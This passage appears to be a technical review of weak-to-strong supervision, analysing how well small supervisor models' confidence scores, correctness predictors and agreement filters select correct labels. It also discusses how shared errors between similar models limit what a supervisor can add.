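If the calibrated supervisor with 70% accuracy assigns a confidence of 0.5 to half of its answers and 0.9 to the other half, keeping the more confident half gives labels that are 90% correct. If the same supervisor were overconfident and reported 0.85 instead of 0.5 and 0.99 instead of 0.9, the more confident half would still contain the same labels. But a fixed threshold of 0.8, which keeps only that half when the supervisor is calibrated, would keep all the labels, and only 70% of them would be correct.

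| Confidence in the two halves | ECE | AUROC | Purity of top half | Share kept at threshold 0.8 | Purity at threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.74 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.85 and 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 70% | 0% | – |

A few true labels are enough to correct the supervisor's overconfidence. Among 100 checked answers, about 50 would have a confidence of 0.85, and about half of those would be right, with a standard error of seven percentage points. This is precise enough to show that 0.85 is far too high. Platt scaling with *a* = 0.77 and *b* = −1.33 then restores the original 0.5 and 0.9. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would work just as well for filtering.

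The supervisor in the last row is calibrated too, but no threshold or rescaling can raise its expected purity above 70%.

Most real supervisors fall between these extremes. To see how much a given AUROC is worth, suppose a supervisor is right half the time, and that the scores of its right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width. The purity of the top half is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

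where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table also gives the purity of the top tenth, which requires a numerical solution.

| AUROC | Purity of top half | Purity of top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 54% | 58% |
| 0.65 | 61% | 73% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 86% |
| 0.85 | 77% | 95% |
| 0.92 | 84% | 99% |

Discarding the least confident 90% of labels barely helps when the AUROC is 0.55. At 0.75, strict filtering leaves fairly clean labels, provided there are enough unlabelled questions to discard most of them.

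### Prompted chat models

A prompted chat model is the easiest supervisor to set up. Below 2B parameters, the AUROC of its stated confidence is close to 0.5. Its token probabilities are probably even worse calibrated than those of the 4B Qwen3 and Gemma 3 chat models, because a smaller model that is equally certain makes more mistakes.

Error ranking is harder to predict. Those 4B models had average AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.80 for their token probabilities, but two older 7B chat models reached only 0.52 and 0.57. A 1B chat model could plausibly fall anywhere between 0.52 and 0.80.

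Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested one such supervisor, Gemma 3 1B, on competition mathematics. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model, on 500 answers selected from the supervisor's answers to about 7,500 problems. The student solved 45.8% of the test problems before training and 51.7% after training on true answers. Training on randomly selected supervisor answers lowered the student's score to 43.0%. Selecting answers by token probability gave 41.3%, and selecting them by stated confidence gave 44.2%. The test has only 500 problems, so the differences between these three results may be noise, but neither kind of confidence was good enough to select labels that improved the student.

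The correctness predictor, which reads the supervisor's activations, selected answers that were correct 95% of the time, and the student reached 51.1%. So the 1B model's activations contained a good deal of information about its errors that was missing from its stated confidence and token probabilities.

### Base models scored by token probability

A small base model is less likely to be badly overconfident, as the free-form tests showed, but its labels may still contain many errors. The calibrated small model in the earlier example has an AUROC of 0.75, yet 80 of its 200 most confident answers are wrong.

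If a model knows almost nothing about a task, it can't be calibrated and also rank its answers usefully by confidence. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which introduced MMLU, that versions of GPT-3 with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters scored 25% to 26%, about the same as guessing. A model that picks the most likely of four options must have at least 25% confidence in its choice. If it is calibrated and its accuracy is 25%, it must therefore have exactly 25% confidence in every answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Current small models know much more, so this limit now matters mainly on difficult subjects.

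### Small models fine-tuned on true labels

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned their supervisors on true labels, which should give the best confidence estimates of the three approaches. The loss rewards probabilities that match how often the answers are right, and the supervisors then label new examples from the same dataset, so there is little distribution shift.

The closest measurements in this size range come from Yan and Guo's decision models. The 0.8B and 2B models had ECEs below 1% and a normalised AURC of about 0.12, but they were trained on 13 million labelled examples. A supervisor trained on a few thousand labels would probably do worse. Dan and Roth's much smaller text classifiers had ECEs of roughly 3% to 8% on familiar data. In tests by Xie and colleagues, Qwen3 4B reached an average AUROC of 0.88 after supervised fine-tuning.

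These results suggest that a fine-tuned supervisor with 0.5B to 2B parameters would have an ECE of a few per cent and an AUROC of perhaps 0.75 to 0.9 on familiar data. This estimate comes from related models, and the supervisors that Burns and colleagues used could differ. It also depends on having labels for the same kind of question. If people can label only easy cases and the supervisor has to label hard ones, its confidence may be much worse, as it was for Dan and Roth's smallest model under distribution shift.

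Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They turned 22 text datasets into balanced yes-or-no tasks and trained the student models on soft labels, which are the supervisor's predicted probabilities. For chess puzzles, they trained the students on only the supervisor's preferred move, without its probability.

On the text tasks, students closed more than 20% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often closed more than half. On chess, students with the smallest supervisors closed almost none of the gap. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually closed only about 10% of it.

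The student's own confidence can partly make up for a weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap closed on the text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term slightly hurt the performance of smaller students, presumably because they have less knowledge of their own.

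### Selecting labels from 0.6B and 1B teachers

Uzunoğlu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how informative a small supervisor's confidence is. They used the base versions of Qwen3 0.6B and OLMo 2 1B as teachers. In the world-knowledge experiments, the teachers answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ (science), OpenBookQA (science and common knowledge) and SocialIQA (everyday social situations). In the chess experiments, they suggested the best move in a puzzle. The teachers could hardly produce valid moves at first, so the researchers briefly fine-tuned them on 10,000 labelled puzzles.

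Every selection method kept the same number of labels. On chess this was 50,000. On each world-knowledge dataset it was the number of questions the teacher had answered correctly, up to 2,000, so a perfect filter could keep only correct labels. Setting the budget this way requires the true answers, which a real user would not have, but it makes the comparison between methods fair.

The table gives average recovery in per cent for the students larger than their teacher: OLMo 2 7B and 13B, and Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B. "Token confidence" is the average log probability of the words in the teacher's answer.

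| Teacher and task | Random labels | Token confidence | Token confidence, five examples in prompt | Stated confidence | Correctness predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, world knowledge | 30 | 32 | 67 | – | 97 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, world knowledge | 83 | 84 | 92 | – | 98 |
| OLMo 2 1B, chess | 70 | 75 | – | 71 | 77 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, chess | 89 | 98 | – | 84 | 105 |

On world knowledge, choosing labels by token confidence was barely better than choosing them at random. One likely reason is that this score doesn't compare the chosen option with the others. A wrong answer in common words can have a higher probability than a correct answer in unusual words.

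Putting five solved questions in the prompt takes very little work and helped a great deal, especially for OLMo. They indicate what kind of answer is needed, so the model's probabilities may depend less on wording. They can also change which option the teacher chooses, so some of the gain may come from better labels rather than better ranking.

On OpenBookQA, training on poorly ranked labels made the student worse. The OLMo teacher answered only 33% of the test questions correctly. The 13B student scored 65.4% without training, 54.2% after training on randomly chosen labels, and 55.4% after training on labels chosen by token confidence. Adding the five examples raised its score to 67.2%. With true labels, it reached 80.0%.

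On chess, where the teachers had been fine-tuned, token confidence beat random selection more clearly. This fits the expectation that fine-tuning on true labels makes token probabilities more informative, although the tasks are too different for a clean comparison. Stated confidence did not work as a replacement for token confidence, and with the Qwen teacher it did worse than random selection for three of the four larger students.

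The chess recovery rates overstate how well every method works, because they count all improvement from a starting score of zero. The untrained students scored zero largely because they did not write valid moves, and even poor labels can teach them the format. This helps explain how training on random labels from a Qwen teacher with 6.9% accuracy could produce a recovery of 89%. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the recovery rates.

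A Qwen3 1.7B teacher gave less consistent results on mathematics problems. Selecting by token confidence raised recovery from 73% to 82% for a 4B student but lowered it from 84% to 79% for an 8B student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran the separate test with Gemma and Llama because Qwen models are known to improve at mathematics even when the training rewards are uninformative.

### Near-perfect results from a correctness predictor

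The correctness predictor did best for both teachers on both tasks. For world knowledge, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on questions labelled as MMLU and applied it to the five other datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.92 for the Qwen teacher and 0.89 for the OLMo teacher, but the scores behind these averages were sharply divided.

| Dataset | Qwen3 0.6B, accuracy (%) | Qwen3 0.6B, AUROC | Qwen3 0.6B, purity (%) | OLMo 2 1B, AUROC | OLMo 2 1B, purity (%) |
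|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 46.2 | 0.998 | 99.5 | 0.996 | 98.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 63.3 | 0.997 | 99.6 | 0.998 | 99.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 38.6 | 1.000 | 100 | 1.000 | 100 |
| SciQ | 71.3 | 0.851 | 98.0 | 0.781 | 92.0 |
| SocialIQA | 43.6 | 0.761 | 90.5 | 0.689 | 75.5 |

The most likely explanation is that the predictor had already seen the questions and answers in the first three datasets. Uzunoğlu and colleagues say that MMLU gave them about 100,000 labelled examples, but Hendrycks and colleagues report that the benchmark has only 15,908 questions, which suggests that the examples came from MMLU's auxiliary training set. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, note that this set includes data from ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, a reading test. The near-perfect scores are on exactly the datasets that appear in both this list and the table.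 They were also measured on those datasets' training questions, which are the most likely to appear in an auxiliary training set.

Other explanations fit less well. The Qwen teacher was much less accurate on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA than on SciQ, so the three datasets are not simply easier. Uzunoğlu and colleagues credit the amount of training data, but that should have helped on SciQ and SocialIQA too.

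A perfect score on OpenBookQA would also require a lot of knowledge, because the predictor would have to tell every right answer from every wrong one on unfamiliar questions, including those on topics the 0.6B teacher knew little about. Even the 14B student, trained on true labels, got 20% of the test questions wrong.

Experiments by Zhou and colleagues show a large difference between learning from related questions and seeing the test questions themselves. When they trained four language models, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, on the auxiliary set, accuracy on OpenBookQA's test questions changed by between −1 and +5 percentage points. When the training data included the test questions of all their benchmarks, three of the four scored above 94%.

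This is still an inference from the number of examples and the pattern of scores. Repeating the test after removing all ARC and OpenBookQA questions from the predictor's training data would show whether it is correct.

SciQ and SocialIQA are therefore better guides to how well the predictor works on new questions. Its average AUROC on these two is 0.81 for Qwen and 0.74 for OLMo. The Qwen figure is close to the 0.82 that Uzunoğlu and colleagues found when they trained and tested a separate predictor within each of the five datasets, without the MMLU data. On SocialIQA, a moderate AUROC was enough for high purity, probably because the limit of 2,000 labels allowed a strict selection.

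The predictor's advantage also looks smaller when measured by recovery on these two datasets. The table shows average recovery for the same six larger students, recalculated from the accuracies Uzunoğlu and colleagues report.

| Datasets | Random labels (%) | Token confidence (%) | Token confidence, five examples (%) | Correctness predictor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 65 | 67 | 84 | 98 |
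| SciQ and SocialIQA | 80 | 84 | 91 | 96 |

The predictor's lead over token confidence with five examples shrinks from 14 to 5 percentage points. Even that smaller lead is uncertain, because true labels improve SciQ scores by only a few points, so small changes in accuracy produce large changes in recovery.

### How much a small model's activations reveal

Chess gives stronger evidence that a small model's activations contain useful information. The predictor, trained on one set of puzzles and tested on different ones, had an AUROC of 0.91 for the Qwen teacher and 0.93 for OLMo.

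In a separate test with the Qwen teacher, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.96 when it read the activations at the end of the suggested move, but only 0.74 when it read them at the end of the question. Until the teacher has suggested a move, the predictor can estimate little more than whether the teacher is likely to solve the puzzle, because there is no move to assess.

Extracting this information takes more labels than a simple rescaling does. In the same series of tests, AUROC was 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. Even 100 labels gave a far better ranking than stated confidence usually does in models of this size. But the labels must come from a similar task. A predictor trained on chess had an AUROC of only 0.56 on the multiple-choice questions.

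Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate takes further labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used 3,000 labelled puzzles to look for a threshold at which no more than 10% of the kept labels would be wrong. For a single threshold that keeps *n* of these puzzles, they add a safety margin to the observed error rate:

$$\text{margin} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Their threshold kept about 16% of the puzzles, or 474 of the 3,000. With δ = 0.1, the margin is 4.9 percentage points, and the threshold met the target on new puzzles. But they had tried 3,000 thresholds, and a strict correction for this replaces δ with δ/3,000. The margin then rises to 10.4 points, so the guarantee would fail even if all 474 labels were correct. Testing fewer thresholds would avoid most of this cost.

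### Confident labels tend to be easy ones

Filtering changes which questions the student sees as well as how many labels are correct. The predictor tended to select easier chess puzzles, which a small teacher is more likely to solve. To find out how much this mattered, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students on randomly chosen labels with the same mix of difficulty. They also trained students on the predictor's puzzles with the official answers in place of the teacher's moves. The table gives student accuracy in per cent, with Qwen3 0.6B as the teacher.

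| Student | Random labels | Random labels, same difficulty | Predictor's choice | Predictor's puzzles, true labels | Usual training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.1 | 24.8 | 25.4 | 24.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 29.7 | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.7 | 32.7 | 38.0 | 36.2 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1 | 35.9 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 39.9 |

Easier puzzles account for most of the gain for the 1.7B student but none of it for the 8B and 14B students. For the 14B student, true labels gave 43.6% on the predictor's puzzles, compared with 39.9% in the usual set-up. The choice of puzzles, as well as the correctness of the labels, therefore helps explain how filtered labels can produce a recovery above 100%.

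The OLMo students did not benefit in the same way. The predictor's labels had a purity of 93%, yet the 13B student reached only 41.5%, compared with 54.5% after training on true labels. Since so few labels were wrong, much of this gap probably arose because the confidence score, though very informative, selected too narrow a set of puzzles.

### Filtering by agreement

A supervisor's consistency offers another way to select labels. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, ask the supervisor each question several times, shuffling the answer options or rewording the question. If the supervisor gives answer *k* in a share $p_k$ of its replies, the entropy is

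$$S = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy of the supervisor's replies to a question is zero if they all agree and rises as they become more varied. Guo and Yang keep the half of the questions with the lowest entropy. In a second method, they keep every question but give more weight to answers that the supervisor repeats often.

The supervisors were 7B models fine-tuned on true labels, so the results may be too optimistic for models of 0.5B to 2B. On all four tests, label accuracy fell steadily as entropy rose. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over four supervisor-student pairs. The filtered and weighted training sets are the same size as the unfiltered one. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most sensible ending to a passage, and ETHICS tests whether it can judge if an action is morally acceptable.

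| Test | Supervisor | Student, all labels | Student, filtered | Student, weighted | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 82.4 | 82.7 | 84.1 | 82.4 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 44.8 | 49.7 | 50.5 | 52.6 | 58.0 |
| ETHICS | 81.6 | 67.0 | 81.6 | 74.1 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.3 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 11.3 |

Filtering improved accuracy in 14 of the 16 combinations of test and model pair, but the average gain was large only on ETHICS, where training on all the labels had made the students much worse than their supervisors. Filtering brought them back to about their supervisors' level. On the other tests, the average gain was about one percentage point or less.

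The shuffled and reworded questions may have helped too, since the students with unfiltered labels did not train on them. The questions probably do not explain the whole gain on ETHICS, because the weighted method also used them and improved accuracy by only half as much.

Agreement cannot detect a mistake that the supervisor makes every time, and Guo and Yang acknowledge that their methods depend on the supervisor's quality. If a supervisor has accuracy *a* and one keeps a share *f* of its labels, at most *a*/*f* of the kept labels can be correct, however good the ranking. Their Llama 2 supervisor solved only 5.8% of the GSM8K problems. If it was about as accurate on the problems it labelled, at least 88% of the labels in the top half would have been wrong even with a perfect ranking. With a supervisor this weak, a filter has to discard nearly all the labels, so it needs both an informative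 score and a very large supply of questions.

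## Supervisors close to the student in ability

A more able supervisor makes fewer mistakes and usually has a lower ECE, but the few experiments that vary the ability gap between supervisor and student do not clearly show that the supervisor's confidence becomes a better guide as the gap narrows. Better confidence may also be less useful when the two models are close in ability, because similar models share many of their errors.

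### One student, three teachers

In the most direct test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on difficult mathematics problems, using answers from Qwen3 1.7B, 4B or 8B. The 8B teacher was a copy of the student before this training. The table gives percentage accuracy on AIME, an American school competition, with recovery in brackets.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Random labels | Token confidence | Stated confidence | Correctness predictor | True labels |
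|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 4.3 | 26.0 (83.5) | 25.6 (78.8) | 25.9 (82.4) | 26.6 (91.0) | 27.4 |
| 4B | 10.9 | 27.2 (84.7) | 26.7 (79.6) | 27.1 (83.7) | 27.9 (91.7) | 28.7 |
| 8B | 18.9 | 26.8 (83.2) | 27.3 (88.4) | 26.5 (80.0) | 27.4 (89.2) | 28.4 |

Selecting labels by token confidence did worse than random selection with the two weaker teachers and beat it only when the model taught itself. Stated confidence never beat random selection.

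The recovery figures make this pattern look stronger than it is. True labels were only about 1.5 points better than random ones, so a half-point change in accuracy moves recovery by about five percentage points. Token confidence changed accuracy by −0.4, −0.5 and +0.5 points. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' significance tests, even the 0.8-point gaps between the predictor and true labels could be due to chance. The results also come from one model family and one task.

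To choose the "random" labels, Uzunoğlu and colleagues sorted the problems by difficulty and drew more from the levels where the teacher was more accurate, which requires knowing the true answers. This probably made the labels more accurate than a plain random draw would have, so the test may understate how much confidence would help someone without those answers.

The correctness predictor's AUROC was 0.830 for the 1.7B teacher, 0.814 for the 4B and 0.809 for the 8B, so it did not rise with teacher size. The figures are not strictly comparable because each teacher makes different errors, but they provide no evidence that a larger teacher's activations reveal more about its errors. The predictor's lead over token confidence shrank from about one point to 0.1 at parity. This could be because token confidence improved, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues do not report its AUROC.

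### Other pairs

The 1.7B teacher's token confidence did help a 4B student, which is closer to it in ability. This fits the pattern, but the teacher and its confidence were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the students or from chance.

The experiment with Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B provides evidence for the opposite. The models had nearly the same accuracy (43.5% and 45.8%) despite their very different sizes, but selecting Gemma's labels by token confidence was no better than selecting them at random.

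In the world-knowledge experiments, some teachers also trained copies of themselves. With five solved questions in the prompt, selecting OLMo 2 1B's labels by token confidence gained more over random labels as the student got larger, from 1.0 point for its own copy to 2.7 for the 7B student and 3.2 for the 13B. With Qwen3 0.6B as teacher, the gain was instead largest for its own copy, at 2.6 points, and between 0.4 and 1.0 for the four larger students.

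Results on chess are better evidence that selection can help with a more able teacher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a chain of Qwen3 models, using each trained student as the next teacher. The table shows the accuracy of the final 14B student.

| Teacher of the 14B student | Random labels (%) | Correctness predictor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 38.1 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained in the chain | 39.1 | 48.2 |

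The predictor's advantage was 6.0 points with the weakest teacher and 9.1 points at the end of the chain. Some of the increase comes from better teaching earlier in the chain, since the 8B teacher scored 40.1% in the filtered chain and 34.2% in the random one. No chain used token confidence.

### What a second opinion is worth

A student already has its own confidence, so the supervisor's is useful only for what it adds. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability *s* and the supervisor gives it *w*, both calibrated. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and the two models use independent evidence, the combined probability *p* satisfies

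$$\text{logit}(p) = \text{logit}(s) + \text{logit}(w)$$

If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the supervisor gives it 0.1, the combined probability is 0.14, and the student should switch to "no". If the supervisor instead gives "yes" 0.4, the two estimates cancel out and the combined probability is 0.5. But if both models rely on the same evidence, the supervisor adds no information, however well calibrated it is.

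The supervisor can correct the student only where they disagree. With accuracies $a_w$ and $a_s$ and independent errors on yes-or-no questions, the supervisor is right in this share of disagreements:

$$\frac{a_w(1-a_s)}{a_w(1-a_s) + a_s(1-a_w)}$$

On binary questions with independent errors, a supervisor with 60% accuracy is right in 14% of its disagreements with a student that has 90% accuracy, so the student should usually ignore the supervisor. When both have 90% accuracy, the supervisor is right in 50% of disagreements, and only confidence can show which model to believe. Informative confidence should therefore matter more in each disagreement as the accuracy gap closes.

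However, the models disagree less often, on 18% of questions in the second case compared with 42% in the first. If the two equally accurate models also share seven of every ten errors, they disagree on only 6%. Even if the student followed its supervisor exactly when the supervisor was right, it could then improve only from 90% to 93%, compared with 99% if the errors were independent.

### How far similar models share errors

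Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce. They first calculate the probability that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \text{average over questions of} \sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

They compare this with $c_{\text{exp}}$, the agreement expected from two unrelated models that give the right option the same average probabilities, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, and spread the rest evenly. With *n* options per question,

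$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they agree completely. For example, two models that are certain of every answer and each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.71.

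Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models on two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions. They compared each model with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that κ rose strongly with accuracy. This trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

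*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong option when both miss a question. More accurate models agreed more often. Two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper concludes that no method of combining answers without true labels can recover these correct answers, but the majority vote's failure does not establish that, because a vote weighted by informative confidence might do better.

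Goel and colleagues also tested whether similarity limits weak-to-strong gains. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 text tasks, using the student-confidence term from Burns and colleagues. The supervisors had already trained on true labels and averaged 79.2% accuracy, somewhat higher than the students' 75.1% before training.

Students gained less on tasks where they were more similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between student and supervisor. Differences in accuracy therefore account for much of the original correlation, and what remains does not prove that similarity caused the smaller gains.

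In the same experiment, the supervisors knew little that the students could not learn from true labels. Students trained on true labels averaged 86.3% accuracy. Either such a student or the supervisor was right on 89.2% of the questions, so the supervisor alone was right on only about 3%. Students trained on weak labels answered 42.2% of those questions correctly. Goel and colleagues attribute this entirely to knowledge gained from the supervisor, but some of it may be chance, since a student from another training run with true labels would also get some of them right.

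### A peer's errors are harder to spot

Kadavath and colleagues found that smaller models' answers are easier to judge, whatever the size of the judge. This suggests another drawback of a supervisor closer to the student in ability. Although it makes fewer mistakes than a weaker supervisor, those it does make may be harder for the student to detect.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested how well their two 12B models could predict each other's successes. They trained each model to estimate P(IK), the probability of answering a question correctly, both for itself and for the other model. When predicting which trivia questions model A would answer correctly, both predictors had an AUROC of 0.863. When predicting model B's successes, the predictor built on B scored 0.872 and the one built on A scored 0.846. A model of equal ability, given the right training labels, could therefore estimate its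 peer's chance of success about as well as the peer could. This means the peer's own confidence can add little, at least before either model has proposed an answer.

Similarity can also bias a student's judgement of its supervisor's labels. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without access to the correct solutions. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. A student that checks a very similar supervisor may therefore accept the mistakes it would make itself.

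### Combining two models' confidence

Model cascades are a practical test of how much a second model's confidence adds. A cascade sends every question to a small model first, then passes some on to a larger one. In *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, Warren and Dras (2025) trained a classifier to identify questions that the 13B-parameter Llama 2 model would get wrong and the 70B-parameter model would get right.

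One version of the classifier used option probabilities computed from the small model's layers. A second version added an estimate of the large model's confidence, which a separate 86-million-parameter model made from the question alone. A third version, included as a benchmark, replaced this estimate with the large model's actual confidence. The table gives the cascade's accuracy in per cent, averaged over every possible share of questions passed on.

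| Test | Small model's top probability | Small model's layers | With large model's estimated confidence | With large model's actual confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 77.6 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 87.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 70.8 | 71.6 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| MMLU | 54.1 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 50.3 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 52.8 |

Adding the large model's actual confidence to the small model's signals changed average accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.5 points. The paper's largest cost saving, 42.5%, is on BoolQ, but the large model's confidence cannot explain it because the small model's layers worked better alone there. Weak supervision would instead add the weaker model's confidence to the stronger model's, which would probably help even less.

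### When the smaller model is more able

A smaller model can be the stronger one on a given task, so closeness in ability has to be measured on that task. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3 4B to read reports of medical trials and decide whether a treatment had increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. It answered 92.7% of 1,218 test questions correctly, compared with 87.5% for Gemma 4 31B, which had no training on the task. After both models were temperature-scaled, Qwen's ECE was 1.7% and Gemma's was 2.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

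The small model alone was right on 100 questions, Gemma alone was right on 37, and both were wrong on 52. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 11. Unclear articles and faulty reference labels may explain some of this overlap.

Li tested whether confidence could identify the questions to pass to Gemma. The table gives combined accuracy in per cent for different ways of choosing these questions.

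| Share passed to Gemma | Small model least confident | Random choice | Gemma most confident | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.3 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 95.7 |
| 20% | 91.7 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 95.7 |
| 50% | 87.7 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 95.7 |

Passing the small model's least confident tenth of questions to Gemma gained 0.7 points, or eight questions, which is well within the margin of error. Passing on the least confident half was worse than passing on a random half, because Gemma did even worse than the small model on those questions. Using Gemma's confidence instead avoided this loss but produced no gain. The small model's confidence was much better at identifying questions that were hard for both models than questions where Gemma was the better choice.

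No rule could have helped much, because there were only 37 answers to gain. If Gemma were the student and the small model its supervisor, the supervisor would be right in 73% of the cases where only one of the two was right. Gemma might then do well to follow nearly all of the supervisor's labels, even without a rule for selecting them.

### Whether the student inherits calibration

Training on soft labels passes the supervisor's probabilities directly to the student. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give bounds on the effect, which are the basis for their advice that supervisors should be well calibrated. For a yes-or-no task, the bounds amount to

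$$\bigl|\text{ECE}_{\text{student}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{supervisor}}\bigr| \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-d}}$$

where *d* is the average KL divergence between their predictions. It is zero if the student copies the supervisor exactly and grows as their probabilities move apart.

This result is false as stated. Suppose "yes" is the correct answer to half of the questions, and a supervisor that cannot tell which half always gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. The supervisor is perfectly calibrated. Its student can tell which half but has learned to imitate the supervisor, so it gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 when "yes" is correct and 0.49 when it is not. Then *d* is about 0.0002, and the formula limits the student's ECE to 0.014. But the student is right every time with only 51% confidence, so its ECE is 0.49.

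A weaker version holds if we group the questions by the supervisor's probability of "yes" and compare each model's average probability in a group with the actual share of "yes" answers. The two models' average gaps can differ by at most $\sqrt{1-e^{-d}}$, so a student that closely copies an overconfident supervisor will be similarly overconfident within these groups. But a calibrated supervisor can still make a more knowledgeable student badly underconfident.

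The original upper limit on the student's ECE also holds if the student's probabilities add no information about the answer beyond the supervisor's probabilities. This is more plausible when the two models share most of their knowledge. A well-calibrated supervisor of similar ability may therefore be a safer source of soft labels than a well-calibrated but much weaker one.

Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to choose the more harmless of two replies, varying the size of both supervisor and student. Larger supervisors produced more accurate students, but calibration did not improve steadily as the gap between supervisor and student closed. The students' ECE first fell and then rose as supervisor size increased. Larger students also tended to have higher ECE. Yao and colleagues consider the U-shaped trend consistent with their theory, but a limit on the difference between two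 calibration errors would not predict that shape, even if the limit were correct.
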